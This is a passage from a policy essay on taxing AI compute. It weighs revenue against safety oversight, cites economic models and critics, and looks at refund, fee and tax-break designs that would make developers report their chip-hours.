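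Matched reports would raise the chance of detection just as much without a tax on chip-hours. With a 70% chance of detection, the $10 million fine was already enough to make hiding a bad bet. The tax raises the chance of detection only if Congress would not otherwise have required the reports, or if the revenue pays for people to check them.

Better detection also doesn't prevent lawful avoidance. If the tax covers only domestic chips, a developer can train abroad and save the full $48 million without hiding anything. Congress could remove that saving by taxing domestic developers on the chips they use anywhere in the world, but some of them might then move their headquarters abroad too.

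## Raising revenue and reducing danger: where the two goals conflict

A treasury and a safety body both want training runs to stay in the country, because the government loses tax and information when one moves abroad, but on most other points their aims differ. The basic problem, as Gordon and Patel describe it, is that a tax that sharply cuts the use of AI leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

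Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on chip time. A 10% tax that reduced this spending by 5% would raise $9.5 billion and delay hardly anyone. A 200% tax that reduced it by 98% would stop most training but raise only $4 billion.

### What each goal asks of the design

A safety body might want a tax to slow dangerous training, or only to reveal it. Slowing training requires a high rate, which conflicts directly with raising revenue. A tax at almost any rate can reveal training, so the conflict in that case is mostly about administration.

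| Design choice | Better for revenue | Better for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tax base | Broad, stable and growing | Training and internal use by a few developers |
| Who files | As few firms as possible | Both the developer and its compute provider |
| Detail | One total | Site, type of chip and chip-hours for each large job |
| Timing | Quarterly returns and later audits | Monthly reports, or notice before training starts |
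| Change over time | More computing to tax | Possibly less of the most dangerous training |

The largest training runs matter much more to a safety body than to a treasury. On the estimates given earlier, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used roughly 5% of its compute. If the tax exempted these runs, a treasury would lose about a twentieth of its revenue from OpenAI, but a safety body would lose the information it most wanted.

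A treasury and a safety body would also react differently to technical progress. Gordon and Patel note that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If developers learned to train the same model with half the operations, the treasury would want to raise the rate, while the safety body would want to lower the reporting threshold, which would bring in many small taxpayers who owed almost nothing.

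### Why economists would leave training untaxed

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things businesses buy to make other things, because it can raise the same money with less harm to the economy by taxing what consumers buy.

Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $100 of chip time or $108 of laboratory work, so it uses the chips. A 10% tax on chip time raises the price of that option to $110, and the company switches to the laboratory. The government collects nothing, and the screening uses $8 more of the economy's resources. A tax on the finished drug would be the same whichever method the company chose, so the company would keep using the chips.

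Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this result to AI. They expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue as AI replaces workers, and they would tax tokens only when the buyer is a final consumer. They treat a tax on chips as a tax on investment, and recommend that any compute tax exempt AI development. Their shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compares taxing compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which the article discloses.)

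Like the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a tax designed on these principles would leave out training and internal use.

The result doesn't hold if production harms people who have no part in it. Korinek and Lockwood include taxing such harms among the standard lessons of public finance, but they note in a footnote that their paper is about raising revenue and does not analyse taxes meant to correct harms from AI, including existential risks. Their argument is therefore compatible with a charge on dangerous training. It is a good argument against defending a broad compute tax on safety grounds, because most computing, like the drug company's screening, poses little danger.

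Their advice also changes for a later, hypothetical stage in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of what they earn. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss much of the economy, so compute taxes would become an important source of revenue. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. A safety body could not wait for that stage, because it would want its meters working before AI systems could run companies without people.

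### The critics and the supporters

Albrecht adds that a tax on compute is passed on to every product that uses it, from weather forecasts to fraud detection. Owners can also install their chips in another country, so in the long run workers may bear much of the burden, through lower wages, instead of the owners. And because compute is a small part of the economy, a tax on it would need a very high rate to raise much revenue. The economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 20% tax causes about four times the loss of a 10% tax.

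By the same arithmetic, a very low tax would do almost no harm. One cent on a $2 chip-hour is a 0.5% tax, and the loss would be about 1/400 of the loss from a 10% tax. Albrecht's case is strong against a compute tax that funds a basic income, but it hardly applies to one whose main purpose is to produce tax returns.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology think tank ITIF, concentrates on growth. It cites a forecast that American productivity will rise by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with often more than 3% a year in the 1960s. Over ten years, 1.4% a year adds up to about 15% and 3% to about 34%, so a tax that kept the economy on the slower path would be extremely expensive. But ITIF doesn't estimate how much growth any particular tax would prevent. A 1-cent electricity tax, which adds 0.7% to the cost of chip time, would probably prevent very little.

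Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to the comparison with tobacco. Governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but computing also advances medicine and engineering, and in general it "is not a vice". This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to reduce all computing, but it applies less to a charge on the few largest training runs, since a safety body does not want to discourage uses such as weather forecasting.

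Supporters reply that the tax system already favours AI. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Those breaks cover everything the companies do, so the share due to AI is smaller. Still, Korinek and Lockwood point out that the tax on an investment can become a subsidy when a company can deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. A modest compute tax might then cancel part of that subsidy, although ending the subsidy would be simpler.

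Supporters also worry about what will happen to the taxes that workers pay. Irwin and colleagues base their case for a token tax partly on Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a tax on wages can raise:

maximum wage tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income and 18% when they receive 20%.

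ITIF calculates that labour's share, which it puts at about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, because economic growth makes up for smaller falls. It has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. This slow decline is good evidence about earlier technology, but it doesn't show what would happen if machines could do nearly all paid work, the case Korinek and Lockwood consider.

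*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that companies replace too many workers because each company bears only part of the resulting fall in spending. Suppose ten similar companies share a market, and one replaces staff, who then spend $1 million less in that market. That company loses $100,000 of sales and its rivals lose $900,000. The proposed tax would charge it the $900,000. The paper also suggests spending the revenue on retraining, which would shrink the problem over time and so reduce the tax. But to collect the tax, a government would need to know how far each company had automated. It could not learn that from a count of chip-hours, so the argument supports taxing layoffs more than taxing compute.

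### Charges designed to reduce danger

Zvi Mowshowitz starts from safety rather than revenue. He rejects a fixed tax on each request to a model because it would encourage companies to get as much as possible out of each request, and therefore to train the most powerful model they could. He would instead tax training runs, with a charge that rises faster than their size, so that companies would prefer smaller models.

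He doesn't give a formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose the charge is $1 million for a run of 10^25 operations and grows with the number of operations raised to the power 1.5. The charge for a run ten times larger is then about $32 million. For the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10^26 operations, it is about $207 million, compared with $35 million under a proportional charge.

A charge like this rewards a developer for dividing training into stages and declaring each one separately. Thirty-five stages of 10^25 operations would pay only $35 million in all. The data tax proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 has a solution to this. It first calculates a fee for any state of a model:

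fee = parameters × bytes of training data × *γ* − allowance

The fee is zero if this is negative, and *γ* is a price that depends on the type of data. The tax on a training run is the fee for the finished model minus the fee for the model the developer started with. A developer who trains in ten stages pays the same total tax as for one long run, because the fee at the end of each stage is subtracted from the tax on the next.

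The proposal sets *γ* so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, its figures for the original ChatGPT, would owe $1 billion:

*γ* = 10^9 ÷ (1.75 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars

With no allowance, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would be 73 cents. The calculation depends heavily on what counts as training data. The 45 terabytes was the web text behind GPT-3 before OpenAI filtered it down to about 570 gigabytes. On the filtered text, the tax on GPT-3 would be about $13 million instead of $1 billion.

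The formula is also less new than it looks. Parameters multiplied by training data is roughly proportional to the number of training operations, so the proposal amounts to a tax on operations with an exemption for small models. Like any such tax, it would miss distillation almost entirely. At $1 billion, about 200 times the cost the proposal assumes for the training run, few developers would train at all. The proposal suggests spending the revenue on a basic income or safety research, but the tax would raise little if it worked as intended.

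The tax's administrative rules might do more for oversight than the charge itself. Developers would write a risk analysis before each project, label each model with the amount of data used to train it, and keep logs from their chips for at least a year. A government could require all of this without taxing compute.

Any tax per operation also rests on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to computation. Carbon dioxide roughly fits this assumption, since a thousand cars do about a thousand times as much harm as one. But the first developer to train a model with a dangerous new ability may add much more risk than the tenth to train a similar model, and a tax on size would charge them the same. A government could tie the charge to the most capable model so far, but then a safety body, rather than a tax inspector, would have to measure capability.

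### Does dearer compute make developers safer?

Even if a tax slowed training, developers might respond by cutting their spending on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Competing developers buy compute at the same price and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, and a disaster hurts everyone. For each developer:

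performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the probability that the developer does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure the developer's productivity, *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

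If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Cutting both therefore improves safety only if *θ* > *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers choose how to respond to a price, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if the same condition holds.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. A tax then leads it to halve both kinds of compute. If *θ* is 2, the chance rises to about 85%. If *θ* is 0.5, it falls to about 77%, because doing less safety work raises the risk more than building a weaker system lowers it.

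Nobody has measured *θ* for the most advanced AI models, so Jensen and colleagues' model cannot show whether a compute tax would help. They also checked their claims numerically for many sets of values rather than proving them, and left out developers who enter or abandon the race. The model does show that making compute more expensive does not necessarily reduce danger.

The model also gives a reason to doubt charges that rise steeply with size. When safety trades off fairly strongly against performance, the model implies that development is safer with a clear leader, who has room to be careful. A charge that fell mainly on the leader would bring its rivals closer, and both might then cut corners on safety. An equal rate for everyone would avoid this.

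A tax could instead exempt the compute that developers spend on safety, but developers could then relabel other compute as safety work, just as they could relabel it as academic research if that were exempt. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that the effect of extra safety compute depends on where it comes from. Taking it from research, unlike taking it from customers, also delays the completion of the technology. In one case the paper considers, moving compute from research to safety increases the danger. A token tax and a training tax could therefore affect risk differently even if they raised the same amount.

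### When a government needs the money

A government that earns money from an activity may become reluctant to restrict it. American states have received yearly payments from cigarette makers since a 1998 settlement, and the payments fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Several states borrowed against the future income. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states, about $2.6 billion. Dozens of states that had once sued the company then supported its request for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced the amount.

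Dependence did not stop governments from reducing smoking, however. States and Congress kept raising cigarette taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. Gambling in Britain provides similarly mixed evidence. In 2018 the government decided to cut the maximum stake on some betting-shop machines from £100 to £2. To replace the lost revenue, it planned to raise the duty on online gaming from 15% to 21%, with both changes taking effect in October 2019. The minister responsible, Tracey Crouch, resigned over the delay, and the government then brought the changes forward to April 2019. Revenue concerns seem to have affected the timing of the stake cut but did not prevent it.

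The compute taxes currently proposed would be too small for the US Treasury to depend on. Representative Salinas's electricity tax, for example, would raise the equivalent of about 0.03% of federal revenue. But the programmes that receive the money could come to depend on it. Osmonbekov reports that Casar's token tax would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. If a safety agency proposed pausing a widely used model, the people who ran or relied on those programmes might object, even though none of them worked in AI.

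Ramzanali notes that about three quarters of federal revenue now comes from taxes on labour. If AI displaced many workers and taxes on AI replaced the lost revenue, the government would also depend on those taxes most when AI systems were most powerful.

Public ownership would create a stronger conflict than any of these taxes. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) presents a tax as the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Senator Sanders's bill takes this approach and would give the government half of each large AI company. If such a company were worth $1 trillion and withdrawing an unsafe model cut its value by 10%, the public fund's stake would lose $50 billion. The bill protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but they would still know how much the fund stood to lose.

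### When payment looks like permission

A charge might also make developers feel entitled to do whatever they have paid for. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for being more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

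Politicians and the public might be more likely than AI companies to treat payment of a compute tax as permission. A developer under criticism could point to the tax it had paid, particularly if legislators had described the tax as covering the harm AI does. The company's own lawyers already distinguish a tax from a licence, and the company probably feels less guilt than a parent who keeps a teacher waiting.

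Congress can at least make clear that paying a compute tax doesn't excuse anyone from AI safety laws. The US tax on gambling applies to illegal bets as well as legal ones, and the statute says that paying it exempts nobody from punishment under other laws. A compute tax could include a similar provision.

### Designs that might ease the conflict

A tax with a very low rate and full reporting serves mainly as a reason to require the reports. The Harrison Act of 1914 charged doctors and dealers in narcotics $1 a year and required them to register with the tax authority. Buyers had to order their supplies on government forms, which the authorities could inspect for two years. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four in 1919, although the Act's real purpose was plainly to control drugs. Officials also used it to prosecute doctors who supplied addicts, so a small tax with detailed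 records can lead to much stricter control than its rate suggests.

A compute tax of one cent per chip-hour would raise about $88 million a year from a million chips running continuously. It would have little effect on investment, create little dependence on the revenue and give developers much less reason to hide their chip-hours than a 10% tax would. A plain reporting law would have the same advantages. Attaching the reporting duties to a low tax might help them pass through budget reconciliation, but the less money the tax raised, the harder it would be to argue that the duties existed to collect it.

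Refunds could make reporting compute cheaper than hiding it. Suppose chip time were taxed at 10%, but a developer got nine tenths of the tax back if its return matched its compute provider's report. Unlike the Swedish refund, this one would not depend on energy output. The developer of the example run would pay $48 million and get $43.2 million back, for a net cost of $4.8 million. If it hid the run and the authority caught it, it would get no refund and would owe the $48 million plus a 75% penalty, or $84 million in total. At a 30% chance of detection, hiding the run would cost $25.2 million on average, far more than reporting it. Under an ordinary 1% tax with the same penalty and chance of detection, reporting would still cost $4.8 million, but hiding would cost only $2.5 million on average, so the developer would save money by hiding the run.

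The high rate would then serve mainly as a fine for secrecy. A reporting law with an $84 million fine would have the same effect and need no refunds, though legislators often set smaller fines. The refund would also have to depend only on accurate reporting, because if it depended on safety work, officials would again have to decide which experiments counted as safety.

Fees that fund a regulator create less dependence on the industry's sales if the law fixes the total. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects $712 million a year from tobacco companies to regulate their products. The total stays the same when people smoke less, and each company pays according to its market share. The $712 million is at least 70 times the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), based on Faivre and Cen's figure.

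Suppose Congress set a total fee of $100 million for AI oversight and split it among large developers in proportion to the chip-hours they used. If they used 50 billion chip-hours in total, the fee would be a fifth of a cent per chip-hour, and the developer of the example run would pay $480,000. If every developer halved its computing, the safety body would still receive $100 million, so it would have no financial reason to want more training.

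The tobacco fee also shows how a tax can help a safety regulator. To calculate each company's share, the FDA requires manufacturers and importers to send it monthly figures and copies of their federal excise tax forms. Because the companies send the copies themselves, the tax authority does not have to release anything. But the forms cover only quantities, and companies report ingredients and health effects under a separate requirement in the 2009 law that created the fee. That law also divided the fee among listed types of product and left out e-cigarettes, so their makers paid no fee for years after the FDA began regulating them. An AI fee based on chip-hours might similarly miss some future way of building powerful models.

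Regulators can also become too accommodating to the companies that fund them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A fee for AI oversight should therefore not come with a promise to approve models by a certain date. Congress could also avoid this problem by funding CAISI out of general revenue, since even $100 million would be a tiny part of the federal budget.

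Tax breaks might be the most effective tool for oversight, because a company that hid its data centre would have to give them up. Virginia's sales tax exemption saves data centre operators about 5.8% of the price of their equipment. At that rate, relief on 100,000 chips costing $50,000 each would be worth about $290 million. A state could grant such relief only to operators that reported their chips, their main customers and each customer's chip-hours. Losing it would cost a company building a large site far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

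Congress could attach a similar condition to the federal rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. It could also require companies that claim the deduction to send their reports directly to CAISI, which would avoid tax secrecy rules. The Senate's parliamentarian might still object that the condition has little to do with the budget.

Conditional relief costs a government nothing extra if the tax break already exists, but it gives officials a reason to keep a subsidy they might otherwise end. It also applies only to owners of new equipment. A developer that rented chips abroad, or relied on chips that had already received the relief, would lose nothing by not reporting. A reporting law could also cover these developers, and would work even if the state later stopped subsidising data centres.
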